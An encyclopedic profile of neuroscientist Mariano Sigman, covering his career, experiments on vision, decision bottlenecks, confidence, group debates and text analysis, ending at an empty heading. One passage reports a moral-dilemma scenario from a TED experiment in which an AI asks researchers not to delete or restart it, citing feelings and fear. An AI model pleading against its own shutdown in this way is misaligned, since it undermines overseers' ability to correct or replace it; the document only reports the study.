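# Mariano Sigman: Neuroscientist, Author and Commentator on AI

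## Education, laboratories and public career

Mariano Sigman is an Argentine neuroscientist who trained as a physicist and later became a popular author and speaker in the Spanish-speaking world. He works in cognitive neuroscience, which studies how the brain produces mental abilities such as seeing, remembering and deciding. Much of his research concerns metacognition, a person's knowledge and judgement of their own thinking, such as how sure they are of an answer. Readers interested in AI are most likely to come across him through *Artificial* (2023), his book on the subject with the technologist Santiago Bilinkis.

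Most accounts of Sigman's life are short biographies from publishers, festivals and speakers' agencies. They share many phrases, probably because they draw on the same publicity, and they disagree on some dates. Universities, funders and academies are more reliable sources where they cover the same facts.

### Physics in Buenos Aires, neuroscience in New York

Sigman was born in Argentina, grew up in Barcelona and studied physics at the University of Buenos Aires. *Mariano Sigman*, a profile from the MUNTREF Art and Science Center at an Argentine university, calls his degree a bachelor's. *Mariano Sigman*, from IMBES, an international society for research on mind, brain and education, calls it a master's. Both terms are probably translations of the Argentine licenciatura, a first degree that usually takes five years or more.

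Sigman then took his doctorate at Rockefeller University in New York under Charles Gilbert, a neurobiologist who studied the visual cortex, and Marcelo Magnasco, a physicist who worked on biological problems. Neurotree's *Mariano Sigman*, an academic family tree that records who trained whom, dates his time with Gilbert to 1997–2002 and with Magnasco to 1998–2002. The speakers' agency Champions Speakers puts the doctorate in 1997 and the physics degree in 1992, but it seems to have mistaken the year Sigman started each course for the year he finished it. Users edit Neurotree, so its dates are not authoritative, but they are consistent with Sigman still publishing from Rockefeller in 2001.

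### Edges in photographs

The 2001 paper is a good example of what a physicist could bring to the study of vision. People effortlessly join separate bits of edge into the outlines of objects. Under one rule, which the Gestalt psychologists of the early twentieth century called "good continuation", two short lines look like parts of one contour if a smooth curve can join them. Neurobiologists later found a possible basis for this in the primary visual cortex, the first part of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. A cell there responds to a bar at a particular place and tilt, and long-range connections tend to link cells that respond to the same tilt. Gilbert had helped to discover those connections. Nobody had measured whether edges in the visible world are arranged in a matching way.

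In *On a common circle*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Sigman, Cecchi and colleagues (2001) analysed about 4,000 black-and-white photographs from a public database. (The free online copy is dated 2018.) They used a filter seven pixels wide to measure how sharply the brightness changed at each pixel, and in which direction. Wherever the change passed a fixed threshold, they recorded an edge and gave it one of 16 orientations. For each combination of two orientations, and each displacement of up to 256 pixels horizontally and vertically, they counted how often the two edges occurred together, which produced a table of about 67 million cells.

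Had the edges been independent of one another, the counts would have been flat. Instead, edges with the same orientation occurred together most often and perpendicular edges least often, and the commonest arrangement of all was two edges lying along the same straight line. For these collinear pairs the correlation *C* fell with the distance *r* according to a power law:

*C*(*r*) = *r*^(−*a*)

Here *a* is a constant. Stretching every distance by a factor λ multiplies the whole curve by λ^(−*a*) without changing its shape, so the pattern is the same in a small detail as in the full view. Physicists call this scale invariance. For vertical edges *a* was about 0.6, so the correlation drops by roughly a third each time the distance doubles. The correlation disappeared when the team shuffled the pixels. It also largely disappeared with a filter that had no preferred orientation, which explains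 why earlier work with such filters had found little long-range structure. Parallel edges lying side by side did not follow a single power law. The team suggested that such pairs sometimes belong to one contour and sometimes to a texture.

Edges with different tilts cannot lie on one straight line, but they can be tangent to the same circle. This happens when they tilt by equal and opposite angles from the line that joins them. For segments at angles φ and ψ, the joining line must therefore run at (φ + ψ)/2 or at right angles to that. For example, edges at 20° and 40° are "cocircular" if the line between them runs at 30° or 120°. In the photographs, pairs of edges were most frequent along the directions this rule predicts, whatever their difference in tilt. The rule has no free parameters that the team could adjust to fit the data, so the agreement is stronger evidence than a fitted curve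 would be.

The method suited a physicist because it treats a large set of images much as statistical physics treats a material. It disregards what any one picture shows and averages over a huge number of pairs to measure how the correlation changes with distance. Other researchers had already found a power law in the brightness of pixels in natural scenes. Sigman and his colleagues extended the approach to shape and proposed that the visual cortex absorbs these regularities through early experience.

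Later work challenged both halves of that argument. *Is the world full of circles?* (2002) showed that similar statistics can arise in scenes where circles are not very common, because a few circular or nearly circular objects can skew the whole distribution. This doesn't dispute the counts, but it weakens any inference from the average pair of edges to the typical contour. In *Statistical structure of lateral connections in the primary visual cortex*, Hunt, Bosking and Goodhill (2011) used data from tree shrews to test whether the long-range connections are cocircular too. They found a surprising diversity, so the match between cortex and world looks looser than the 2001 paper suggested. The geometric regularity itself has held up better. Hunt and his co-authors treated it as established and noted that it can predict how well people group contours.

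### Paris and the two laboratories

Sigman moved to Paris for postdoctoral work with Stanislas Dehaene, a cognitive neuroscientist at the Collège de France. Champions Speakers dates this to 2003, while Neurotree gives no date. He changed subjects there and, according to IMBES, went to study decision making, consciousness and cognitive architecture, or how the mind's basic operations fit together.

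In 2006 he returned to the University of Buenos Aires and founded the Integrative Neuroscience Laboratory in its physics department. The group included physicists, biologists, computer scientists, psychologists, linguists, educational scientists and artists. It mainly studied decisions, especially how people form beliefs and become confident in them. It relied heavily on large collections of text and recorded choices. The group later focused more on education. It ran many of its projects in Argentine schools, and Sigman set out to extend the work to hundreds of thousands of children through One Laptop per Child, a programme that supplies cheap computers to pupils.

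The fullest statement of Sigman's research aims is in the James S. McDonnell Foundation's summary of his grant, *From single decisions to mental programs*. The American foundation awarded $600,000 over six years. Sigman began with the observation that people easily understand jokes, which he took to be far beyond the most powerful computers, yet struggle to multiply 1279 by 563, which the most primitive calculator can do. He hypothesized that the brain is a hybrid. In this view, most of its work consists of fast inferences that weigh many possibilities in parallel, guided by past learning. Conscious reasoning is a slower layer on top that takes one step at a time, like the symbol-processing computer that the mathematician Alan Turing described.

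The hypothesis led to three lines of research. The first is about how brain tissue, which is built so differently from a computer, can carry out step-by-step operations at all. The second is about metacognition. Multiplication feels hard and getting a joke feels effortless, although the joke is the harder computational problem, and Sigman wanted to know why the feeling of effort is such a poor guide to computational difficulty. The third is about teaching. Sigman proposed to test the idea that children teach spontaneously and that teaching helps make their knowledge explicit, which is the opposite of the natural assumption that people can only teach what they already know explicitly. The premise about jokes is dated, since large language models (AI systems trained on huge amounts of text to continue and produce language) now explain jokes readily, but the question about felt effort does not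 depend on it.

The James S. McDonnell Foundation does not give a year for the award. It lists the grant twice, once under Universidad Torcuato Di Tella, a private university in Buenos Aires, and once under the Fundación Ciencias Exactas y Naturales. The most likely explanation is that the money moved with Sigman, who founded a second laboratory, the Laboratorio de Neurociencia, at Di Tella in 2014.

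That laboratory has worked with musicians, chess players, teachers, magicians and ordinary volunteers, and its research has continued under other people. Joaquín Navajas, whom Neurotree lists as a former research assistant of Sigman's, studies collective judgement and public opinion. Andrea Goldin works on learning in children. Recent papers in the repository of Universidad Torcuato Di Tella include a test by Goldin and colleagues of Mate Marote, a computer game meant to exercise young children's executive functions (the abilities used to plan, concentrate and hold back impulses), and a dataset by Navajas and colleagues of the reasons people give for and against vaccination. The laboratory's research has since extended to AI. CONICET's *Postdoctoral strategic topics*, a record from Argentina's national research council, describes a project under Navajas on using large language models to improve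 mathematics teaching.

### The Human Brain Project and the Pius XI Medal

According to nearly every biography, Sigman was "a director" of the Human Brain Project and the only person from Latin America to have held that title. The project, one of the European Union's largest research efforts, ran from October 2013 to September 2023. The Human Brain Project's *Pioneering Digital Neuroscience* puts its size at 155 institutions in 19 countries and its cost at 607 million euros, including partners' contributions. The project's first task was to build computing platforms for brain research, including ones for brain simulation, medical data and robotics. Its distant goal was to emulate the computational powers of the human brain.

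According to the MUNTREF Art and Science Center, Sigman directed the "Decision making program" of the Human Brain Project. This was a senior scientific role in one area, rather than leadership of the whole project, which had thirteen subprojects in its first phase alone. CORDIS, the EU's database of funded research, lists 116 participants for that phase, from places as far apart as Lausanne, Knoxville and Wenzhou, but none in Argentina, so neither of Sigman's universities was a formal partner at the start. He may have had a link through Paris, since his former supervisor took a close interest in the project. Dehaene and Changeux (2014), in *Human Brain Project*, presented it to readers of the Collège de France's newsletter. It remains unclear when Sigman took up the role and through which partner.

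In 2016, Sigman received the Pius XI Medal from the Pontifical Academy of Sciences, the Vatican's scientific academy. According to TWAS, the World Academy of Sciences, members of the Pontifical Academy nominate exceptional scientists for the medal early in their careers. Brisbane Writers Festival's *Mariano Sigman* says he was made "a Laureate" of the academy, which means that he won its prize, not that he became a member. The academy's statutes limit it to 80 members, all appointed for life.

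Other honours include a career development award from the Human Frontier Science Program, which funds life sciences research internationally, and a young researcher's prize from the Collège de France. Several biographies add Argentina's "National Prize of Physics", which Champions Speakers dates to 2011. The MUNTREF profile lists no prize by that name, but it does list the Enrique Gaviola Award, from a national academy of sciences, which may well be the same award.

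### Madrid and the books

From about 2019, Sigman's career shifted towards Spain. The agency Champions Speakers lists a visiting professorship at Carlos III University of Madrid that year and the founding in 2020 of Sigmind, a company that applies AI to mental health diagnosis. The Thinking Heads agency's profile, *Mariano Sigman*, lists Madrid as the city he travels from.

His current post is less certain. The most recent dated entry, from Champions Speakers, lists him as director of research and education at Scienseed, a science communication company, in 2025. Speakers Associates' *Mariano Sigman* lists him as an associate professor at Di Tella and a principal researcher at CONICET, while an undated page from the Swedish publisher Bokförlaget Stolpe still lists him as director of the Di Tella laboratory. The first two descriptions could both be true, because a researcher can keep an Argentine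 affiliation while working in Madrid, but the third is probably out of date.

Alongside his scientific work, Sigman wrote newspaper columns, worked in radio and television, and gave two TED talks, which the agency HiCue Speakers dates to 2016 and 2017. He also made art from research. "Morphology of gazes", one of the projects he directed at the MUNTREF centre, was shown in New York, Moscow and Japan, and at the Venice Biennale in 2017.

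Sigman has written four books for general readers. *La vida secreta de la mente* came out in 2015, and HarperCollins published it in English as *The Secret Life of the Mind* in 2017. *El poder de las palabras* (*The Power of Words*) followed in 2022 and *Artificial*, written with Bilinkis, in 2023. Thinking Heads lists *Amistad* (*Friendship*) as the most recent but gives no year, so it probably came out in 2023 or later.

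## Controlled experiments on decisions, confidence and learning

Sigman describes the brain as a hybrid, with a slow serial process on top of fast parallel ones. This idea has roots in experiments he did in Paris with Dehaene, in which they tried to find out which part of a very simple task the mind cannot do for two tasks at once.

### The central bottleneck

When two signals come close together and each needs a quick response, people respond late to the second. Psychologists call this delay the psychological refractory period. The standard explanation divides a task into three stages: perceiving the signal, deciding on a response and carrying it out. Perceiving and responding can overlap with any stage of another task, but two decisions cannot overlap. The decision stage is therefore a central bottleneck, and the second decision has to wait until the first is finished.

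Suppose each task takes 400 milliseconds (ms) on its own: 100 ms to perceive the signal, 200 ms to decide and 100 ms to respond. The table gives times in milliseconds from the first signal.

| | Perceive | Wait | Decide | Respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First task | 0–100 | none | 100–300 | 300–400 |
| Second task, signal at 50 | 50–150 | 150–300 | 300–500 | 500–600 |
| Second task, signal at 300 | 300–400 | none | 400–600 | 600–700 |

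With a gap of 50 ms, the second response comes at 600 ms, which is 550 ms after its own signal instead of 400. With a gap of 300 ms, the first decision is over before the second task needs the bottleneck, so the delay vanishes. In general:

wait = max(0, *P*₁ + *D*₁ − *P*₂ − gap)

*P*₁ and *D*₁ are the times the first task needs for perception and decision, and *P*₂ is the time the second needs for perception. The formula also predicts that a slower decision in the first task delays the second task, but a slower movement does not. It predicts that if the second signal is harder to perceive, the extra time adds no delay when the gap between the signals is short, because the person would have spent that time waiting anyway.

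Sigman and Dehaene (2005), in *Parsing a Cognitive Task*, used these predictions to work out which stage each part of a task belongs to. Participants decided with the right hand whether a number was larger or smaller than 45, and with the left hand whether a tone was high or low. The gap between the number and the tone varied from 0 to 1,025 ms. Sixteen people did the number task first and another sixteen did the tone task first. Three changes made the number task harder: writing the number as a word, choosing a number close to 45, or requiring two taps of the key.

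| Harder version | Delay passed on to a tone task that came second (short gaps) | Extra time when the number task came second, short gaps | The same, long gaps | Stage affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word instead of digits | 87 ms | none | 68 ms | Perception |
| Number close to 45 | 100 ms | 86 ms | 92 ms | Decision |
| Two taps | none | 255 ms | 215 ms | Response |

("None" means no statistically significant effect.) Each change produced the pattern that the model predicts for a single stage. For example, reading a word took longer than reading digits, but this didn't delay the response when the number task came second at a short gap, because the extra reading time fell within the wait.

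The experiment also explained why response times vary so much from one trial to the next. Sigman and Dehaene modelled the decision as a random walk, in which noisy evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold:

d*V* = *α* d*t* + *σ* d*z*

Here *V* is the evidence so far, *α* is the average rate at which it grows and *σ* d*z* is random noise. With the threshold set at 1, the average decision takes 1/*α*. A number like 47 gives a lower *α* than 65 does, so the decision takes longer and the noise has more time to spread the responses out. A slower movement should delay every response by the same amount. The results from another ten volunteers, who did only the number task, fit these predictions. Having to tap twice added 249 ms to their average response time but only about 1 ms to the standard deviation, while a close number added 41 ms to the average and 19 ms to the standard deviation.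 In the simplest version of the task, deciding took about 550 ms and everything else about 180 ms.

People were unexpectedly slow on the first task, even when the second came one second later. The number task took 756 ms when it came first and 678 ms when it came second, and the tone task took 720 and 518 ms. *Choice and Uncertainty Clog the Bottleneck of Central Processing* (Dantzker, 2006) explained that a purely passive queue should not slow the first task at all. Sigman and Dehaene's model fitted the second responses only after they added a fixed delay of 75 to 125 ms. They suggested that the first signal gives warning of the second, or that people need time to prepare for two tasks in a set order. In a follow-up, *Dynamics of the Central Bottleneck* (2006), Sigman and Dehaene made the order of the tasks uncertain and found evidence for active preparation in addition to the bottleneck.

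Response times alone cannot show what causes the queue in the brain. Sigman and Dehaene made the two tasks as separate as possible, one visual and one auditory, and acknowledged that long practice can make the bottleneck negligible. Psychologists still debate the model, as *Is Immediate Processing of Presupposition Triggers Automatic or Capacity-Limited?* notes, and some prefer models in which two decisions can proceed in parallel. If the tasks shared capacity, the first response should normally be slower at short gaps. Sigman and Dehaene found no such slowing, but people could produce the same result by giving priority to the first task.

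### Delays that people do not notice

In the example above, the second response is 150 ms late. In *Limits on introspection* (2008), Corallo, Sackur and colleagues, including Sigman and Dehaene, tested whether people are aware of such a delay. After every trial, participants estimated how long they had taken to respond. Their estimates closely followed their real response times when they had one task, but when they had two, the delay from the bottleneck was "totally absent" from the estimates. A person in the example would take 550 ms to give the second response but estimate about 400 ms.

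Corallo and colleagues concluded that people's sense of how long a task takes covers only the time when the central stage of processing is available to it. This is a limit on metacognition, because people misjudge their performance when they try to do two things at once. But participants gave their estimates after the trial, so the method cannot distinguish a wait they never noticed from one they forgot. *The surprising role of stimulus modality in the dual-task introspective blind spot* (2021) favours an explanation based on memory, and reports that the effect depends on which senses the two signals use.

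The blind spot is also narrower than it first seemed. In *Subjective estimates of total processing time in dual-tasking*, Bratzke and Bryce (2022) asked people to judge how long the whole trial took, as well as each response. Participants again missed the delay in the second response, but their estimates of the total reflected both the gap between the signals and the difficulty of the second task. The total is arguably more useful than the individual response times for scheduling two tasks.

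### Which evidence makes people confident

Back in Buenos Aires, Sigman's group studied confidence, a person's estimate of how likely their choice is to be correct. In *The construction of confidence in a perceptual decision* (2012), Zylberberg, Barttfeld and Sigman showed 19 students a cloud of moving dots for 700 ms. The students looked up or down to show which way they thought the dots were drifting, then marked their confidence on a scale. The computer adjusted the difficulty so that the students were right about 67% of the time.

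The motion in each cloud fluctuated at random, so a cloud that drifted downwards overall might briefly contain extra upward motion. Each student did 1,200 trials, enough for the team to infer which fluctuations had influenced the answers. If the trials in which people chose "up" contained, on average, extra upward motion 200 ms after the start, motion at that moment must have affected the choice. The team compared high- and low-confidence trials in the same way.

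Choices depended about equally on motion in the chosen direction and on a lack of motion in the other. Confidence depended mainly on motion in the chosen direction, and the team described confidence as "virtually blind" to the opposing evidence. The evidence affected choices throughout the display but stopped affecting confidence after about a quarter of a second.

Opposite motions are partly correlated in a display with a fixed number of dots, so the team ran a second experiment with two flickering patches. Five people chose the brighter patch and gave their confidence with the same key press. The brightness of both patches influenced the choice, but confidence rose mainly with the brightness of the chosen patch.

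The statistics were not strong. The key test in the dot experiment (*t* = 1.84 with 18 degrees of freedom) passes the usual 5% threshold only if it is one-tailed, meaning it tests for a difference in one direction, and five people is a very small sample. But the result has held up. *Paradoxical evidence weighting in confidence judgments for detection and discrimination* (2023) reports the same bias when people chose between two options, and the same early influence of the evidence.

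Zylberberg and colleagues then compared the brightness results with models of decision making. In a "race" model, evidence for each option accumulates separately, and the first option to reach a threshold wins. In a random walk, only the difference in evidence between the options counts. Neither model reproduced the bias. A model halfway between them did so reasonably well, provided that confidence depended on how quickly the person decided. The experiments cannot show when confidence forms. People may form it while deciding, or reconstruct it afterwards from a distorted memory of what they saw.

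### Confidence as a Bayesian probability

Meyniel, Sigman and Mainen (2015), in *Confidence as Bayesian Probability*, proposed that the many things researchers call confidence can all be defined as the probability that something is true, given the evidence and what the person or brain already knows. They distinguished two forms. Distributional confidence is a neural representation of a whole range of possibilities, such as how likely each direction of motion is. Summary confidence reduces this to one number, such as a 70% chance that "up" was right. Ideally the brain would calculate summary confidence from distributional confidence, but it may give up some accuracy to get a number that many of its systems can use.

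The brightness task shows what the simplest version of this idea predicts. Suppose that the target patch is brighter than the other by *μ* on average, that both flicker with the same variance *σ*², and that the target is equally likely to be on either side. If the person sees brightness *L* on the left and *R* on the right, Bayes' rule gives:

log [*P*(target on left) / *P*(target on right)] = *μ*(*L* − *R*)/*σ*²

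In its simplest form, the Bayesian probability depends only on the difference between *L* and *R*. Making the left patch one unit brighter should therefore raise confidence in "left" exactly as much as making the right patch one unit dimmer. The participants in 2012 did not behave like this, so they were not reporting that probability.

The 2023 replication describes two more elaborate Bayesian models that reproduce the bias when people choose between two options. In one, the noise in perception depends on the stimulus, and in the other, attention follows the person's goals. Both also predicted that, when people only had to say whether any signal was present, evidence on either side would count in favour of "yes", but participants gave some of that evidence negative weight. *Tuned inhibition in perceptual decision-making circuits can explain seemingly suboptimal confidence behavior* (Maniscalco,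 Odegaard and colleagues, 2021) offers a biological explanation. In its model, confidence relies on neurons that receive little inhibition from neurons favouring the other option, so they are largely unaffected by the opposing evidence.

Other tests of the Bayesian account have had mixed results. Aitchison, Bang and colleagues (2015), in *Doubly Bayesian Analysis of Confidence in Perceptual Decision-Making*, found that people were mostly Bayesian when they chose first and rated their confidence afterwards, but less so when they did both at once. This difference in procedure cannot fully explain the 2012 bias, which appeared with both procedures. Adler and Ma (2018), in *Comparing Bayesian and non-Bayesian accounts of human confidence reports*, found that people take the uncertainty of their perception into account, but simple rules of thumb describe their ratings better than Bayes' rule.

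*Confidence reports in decision-making with multiple alternatives violate the Bayesian confidence hypothesis* (2020) provides the clearest evidence against the Bayesian account, using choices among three options. If a person gives the options probabilities of 50%, 50% and 0% in one case, and 50%, 25% and 25% in another, the first option is equally likely to be right in both, so a Bayesian who chose it would be equally confident in both. Participants' confidence depended more on the gap between the best option and the next best, which is zero in the first case and 25 points in the second. With only two options, the gap is 2*p* − 1, where *p* is the probability of being right. Because the gap rises with *p*, such experiments could easily fail to show which of the two confidence depends on.

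Locke, Landy and Mamassian (2022), in *Suprathreshold perceptual decisions constrain models of confidence*, still describe a "substantial debate" about how people compute confidence. On the evidence so far, Bayesian probability is more useful as a standard for judging people's confidence than as a description of how they arrive at it. Meyniel and colleagues allowed for an imperfect summary, so the later results do not refute them outright, but their theory is hard to test because it does not predict which errors will occur.

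### Brain activity under anaesthesia

Sigman also helped to analyse a study of what changes in the brain when consciousness is lost. Barttfeld, Uhrig and colleagues, in *Signature of consciousness in the dynamics of resting-state brain activity* (2015), scanned three macaques while they were awake and under moderate and deep sedation with the anaesthetic propofol. They measured how activity in 82 regions of the cortex rose and fell together, sorted the changing patterns into seven "brain states", and ranked the states by how closely they matched the known anatomical connections between regions. In awake monkeys, a state's resemblance to the anatomy was unrelated to how often it occurred. Under sedation, the states that most resembled the anatomy occurred most often. The closest match was present about 16% of the time in awake animals and 48% under deep sedation, while the two least similar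 states never appeared under sedation. Negative correlations, in which one region's activity rises as another's falls, almost vanished under sedation. Long-distance correlations survived, so they cannot by themselves be a sign of consciousness. Three animals are a small sample, and a drug can change brain activity in ways unrelated to awareness. Uhrig et al. (2018) partly addressed the second problem by extending the work to other anaesthetics. According to *Deep brain stimulation of the thalamus restores signatures of consciousness* (2022), researchers later confirmed the pattern in patients with disorders of consciousness.

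### The Mate Marote trial

The laboratory took its work into schools with a trial of Mate Marote, the computer game for exercising young children's executive functions. In *Far transfer to language and math of a short software-based gaming intervention* (2014), Goldin, Sigman and colleagues tested it on six-year-olds from poor families over about three months. A control group played other computer games, so attention and the novelty of using a computer could not easily explain a difference. The aim was "far transfer", an improvement in something the games do not practise. Some executive functions improved and others did not. School marks also rose but, as Mackey et al. (2017) point out, only among children with low attendance. The games may have helped these children make up for missed lessons, but an effect that appears in only one subgroup is more likely to be a fluke, and a three-month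 trial cannot show whether it lasts. A later paper, *The Long and Winding Road to Real-Life Experiments* (2024), examined whether the software's built-in tests work without researchers in the room. They mostly did, although response times on timed tasks differed from what the researchers expected. Broader evidence gives reason for caution about the marks. A meta-analysis in the Association for Psychological Science's *Perspectives on Psychological Science* found that training working memory produced no convincing gains in reading comprehension or arithmetic when the control group also received some treatment. *The effectiveness of serious games for training of attention and executive functions* (2026) reviewed nine studies and found that children reliably improved at what they practised, but far transfer varied and was often absent.

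### *La vida secreta de la mente*

*La vida secreta de la mente*, which Sigman wrote for general readers, covers many of the same topics. In it he argues that experiments can explain parts of mental life that seem private or mysterious, including hunches, dreams and the sense of being sure. The six chapters start with how babies think and go on to decisions and trust, consciousness, dreams and altered states, and the brain's capacity to change. The last chapter, on education, takes up the idea from his McDonnell grant that children are natural teachers.

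The book's chapters on decisions and consciousness are the closest to the research in this section. The first deals with how people come to trust their own choices, and the second with how doctors can look for awareness in patients who cannot respond. Much of the book draws on other scientists' work, so it covers more ground than Sigman's own papers. It came out in 2015, before most of the later tests of the Bayesian account, so readers interested in how people judge their own certainty will also need the newer studies.

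## Experiments with live audiences and computer analysis of speech

The laboratory experiments measured the confidence of people who decided alone. To study what happens when people discuss their answers, Sigman ran experiments with audiences at TED events, which are conferences of short talks. An audience gave him thousands of volunteers at once, but he had at most 15 minutes with them.

### Small groups and the wisdom of crowds

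The average of many independent guesses is often closer to the truth than most single guesses, an effect known as the wisdom of crowds. Suppose that all the guesses share an error *b*, such as a tendency to guess too low, and that each person adds an error of their own with variance *σ*². The expected squared error of the average of *n* independent guesses is then:

*b*² + *σ*²/*n*

Averaging cancels the personal errors but leaves the shared one. If people influence each other, their personal errors become correlated and cancel less well. With a correlation of *ρ*, the second term becomes *σ*²[*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*], which never falls below *ρσ*² however large the crowd. This is the usual argument for keeping guesses independent.

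Sigman tested the argument at a TEDx event in Buenos Aires in September 2015. *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017) reported the results, which *Nature Human Behaviour* published in 2018. From the stage, Sigman asked 5,180 people eight questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. They had 20 seconds to write down each answer and how sure they were of it. They then formed groups of five, with a sixth person to take notes, and had one minute per question to agree on answers to four of the questions. Finally, everyone answered all eight questions again alone.

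Many groups had at least one answer sheet missing, so the main comparison uses the 280 complete groups of five, or 1,400 people. The average of four group answers had 49.2% less error than the average of all 1,400 initial guesses. Group answers were more accurate than their members' initial guesses only when three or more groups were combined. People's individual error also fell by 31% after the discussion. On questions that nobody had discussed, second guesses reduced the crowd's error by less than 3%, so guessing again does not explain the gain.

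Discussion seems to have helped by reducing the shared error. The group answers were less biased than the average of the members' first guesses, although the evidence for this is modest (*p* = 0.03). Suppose people guess the tower 40 metres too low on average, with a standard deviation of 100 metres. The average of 1,400 guesses will still be about 40 metres too low. If group answers are only 10 metres too low on average, with a standard deviation of 50 metres, the average of four will typically be off by about 27 metres.

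Within each group, people's answers moved closer together, as the usual argument predicts. But the groups had no contact with one another, so one group's mistakes did not spread to the others. Taking each person from a different group gave 26% less error than taking the same number of people from fewer groups.

Navajas and his co-authors simulated seven rules for combining a group's first guesses, including taking the median, ignoring outliers and following the most confident member. The real groups were more accurate than all seven, so they were not simply applying such a rule. When 100 students repeated the experiment in a laboratory, they rated sharing arguments and reasoning together as the main way they had reached agreement. The students may have overrated their own reasoning, but the lower accuracy of the simulated rules supports their account.

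Some of the published *p*-values are below 10^(−40), but they overstate the certainty because they come from 1,000 random samples of the same audience answering the same four questions. The laboratory version reused those questions. Some support comes from *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), which cites both the experiment and work by Becker and colleagues (2019) as evidence for short group discussions. Becker and colleagues found that social influence made crowds more accurate even when their members had political biases.

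### Can groups agree on moral questions?

Moral questions have no agreed correct answer, so in the next experiments Sigman's team measured agreement instead of accuracy. He ran one with Dan Ariely, a behavioural economist at Duke University, at the 2017 TED conference in Vancouver. *Reaching Consensus in Polarized Moral Debates* (Navajas, Álvarez Heduan and colleagues, 2019) analysed complete groups totalling 582 people in Vancouver and 3,288 at a TEDx event in Buenos Aires. Participants rated how acceptable an action was, from 0 to 10, and how confident they were. They then had two minutes in groups of three to agree on a rating, or to record that they could not.

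| Action | City | Mean individual rating before discussion | Mean group rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siblings have sex once, in secret, with contraception | Buenos Aires | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| Parents smother a crying baby to save the family from soldiers | Buenos Aires | 4.1 | 4.5 |
| A couple choose an abortion at 20 weeks | Buenos Aires | 5.0 | 4.6 |
| Researchers delete an AI that asks them not to | Buenos Aires | 6.6 | 7.2 |
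| The same AI dilemma | Vancouver | 7.2 | 8.1 |
| A company lets parents select embryos for looks and intelligence | Vancouver | 3.6 | 2.9 |

(The group ratings cover only groups that agreed, so the difference between the columns is not a pure effect of discussion.)

The AI dilemma has two published wordings. In their TED talk, *How can groups make good decisions?*, Sigman and Ariely describe a researcher who has to restart an AI at the end of each day. The AI asks not to be restarted, saying it has feelings, would like to enjoy life and would no longer be itself. The researcher believes it has become conscious but restarts it anyway. In the paper, researchers delete the program every night and start it up in a different version, and the program says it is afraid. Deletion sounds more final than a restart, which could affect people's answers. The paper gives the "delete" version for both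 cities, so it is unclear which wording the Vancouver audience judged. The median rating was 8 in both places, so most people found the researchers' action acceptable.

Judging by the number of revised ratings, nearly three-quarters of the Buenos Aires debates ended in agreement. Groups agreed more often when their first ratings were evenly spread, such as 0, 5 and 10, than when two members were close together, such as 0, 9 and 10. Majority rule should produce the opposite pattern. Agreement was also more likely when the person in the middle was confident. People with middling views are usually unsure, but 29% of those who chose 5 rated their confidence at 8 or more. Navajas and colleagues called such people "confident grays" and suggested that they mediate between the extremes. The middle person's opinion also had the most influence on the group's rating.

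People who give an extreme answer may drift towards the middle simply because someone asks them again. To test this, the team had 98 students rate the Buenos Aires scenarios twice without discussing them. Only 12.8% of those with extreme views changed their rating, compared with 45.5% after a discussion. However, the students' answers suggested that drift explains part of the advantage of evenly spread groups.

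The evidence that confident moderates helped groups agree is indirect, because nobody recorded the conversations or assigned these people to groups at random. Groups that included them may have agreed more easily for some other reason. Discussion did not reliably make opinions milder. The group's average moved towards the middle of the scale in 42.5% of debates and away from it in 41.1%, although the moves towards the middle were larger.

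The talk is less careful than the papers. Sigman and Ariely put the Buenos Aires crowd in the Eiffel Tower experiment at more than 10,000, about twice the published figure. They also said that groups consistently used a "robust average", which gives little weight to outlying answers. This was one of the seven rules that could not account for the groups' accuracy in 2015. It fits the moral debates better, since the middle person had the most influence in those. Sigman and Ariely ended by suggesting that small debates could help build a better democracy. The experiments support this for factual estimates, but for moral debates they can show only that people agreed, not that the answer they agreed on was better.

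### How a computer measures coherence

Sigman also studied language with Guillermo Cecchi, his co-author on the 2001 paper about edges in photographs. They looked for statistical patterns in large collections of text, as they had in large collections of images. This work produced measures such as semantic coherence, a computed score of how close in meaning successive phrases of a speech or text are.

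The first step is to turn words into vectors, or lists of numbers. A method called latent semantic analysis starts with a table of how often each word occurs in each of many documents. Sigman and his colleagues used 37,651 documents of the kind that American students read up to the first year of college. The method then compresses the table to about 300 numbers per word. Because words with related meanings tend to occur in the same documents, their vectors end up pointing in similar directions.

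The computer then splits a speech into phrases and averages the vectors of the words in each phrase. Finally, it measures the angle *θ* between the vectors **a** and **b** of neighbouring phrases:

cos *θ* = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|)

The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Suppose that each phrase has two numbers instead of 300, and that three successive phrases have the vectors (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1). The cosine is 0.8 for the first pair and 0.6 for the second, so the average coherence is 0.7 and the minimum, which marks the sharpest jump in topic, is 0.6.

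As a check, the team shuffled sentences in chapters of *Moby Dick*, *Pride and Prejudice* and four other classics. The coherence score fell as they moved more sentences. However, the measure does not assess grammar or logic, and a speaker who repeats the same phrase would get a perfect score.

### Introspection in ancient texts

*A quantitative philology of introspection* (Diuk, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues, 2012) used the same kind of word vectors to examine the psychologist Julian Jaynes's argument that people became more introspective during the first millennium BC, and that ancient literature shows the change. The team, which included Sigman and Cecchi, measured how close each word of a text was to the word "introspection", rather than measuring coherence between phrases. A text could score highly without containing the word, as long as it used related ones.

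The New Testament scored higher than the Old, and Augustine's *Confessions*, from about AD 398, scored higher still. Scores for Greek texts rose steeply until about 400–300 BC and then fell, before a slower rise in Roman writing. In twentieth-century books, scores dropped around both world wars and climbed steadily after 1945. A set of 200 other basic words did not show the same pattern.

These results are stronger evidence about books than about the minds of the people who wrote them. The vectors came from modern American English, so the team had to analyze the ancient works in translation, and some of the differences may come from the translators. The cut-off for counting a word as introspective was arbitrary. The team also treated the Old Testament as a single document because its books are hard to date. Diuk and his co-authors acknowledged that the link between a culture's writings and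 its people's mental lives is complex. The rise and fall of introspection in Greek and Roman texts fits social upheaval at least as well as a lasting change in consciousness.

### Predicting psychosis from interviews

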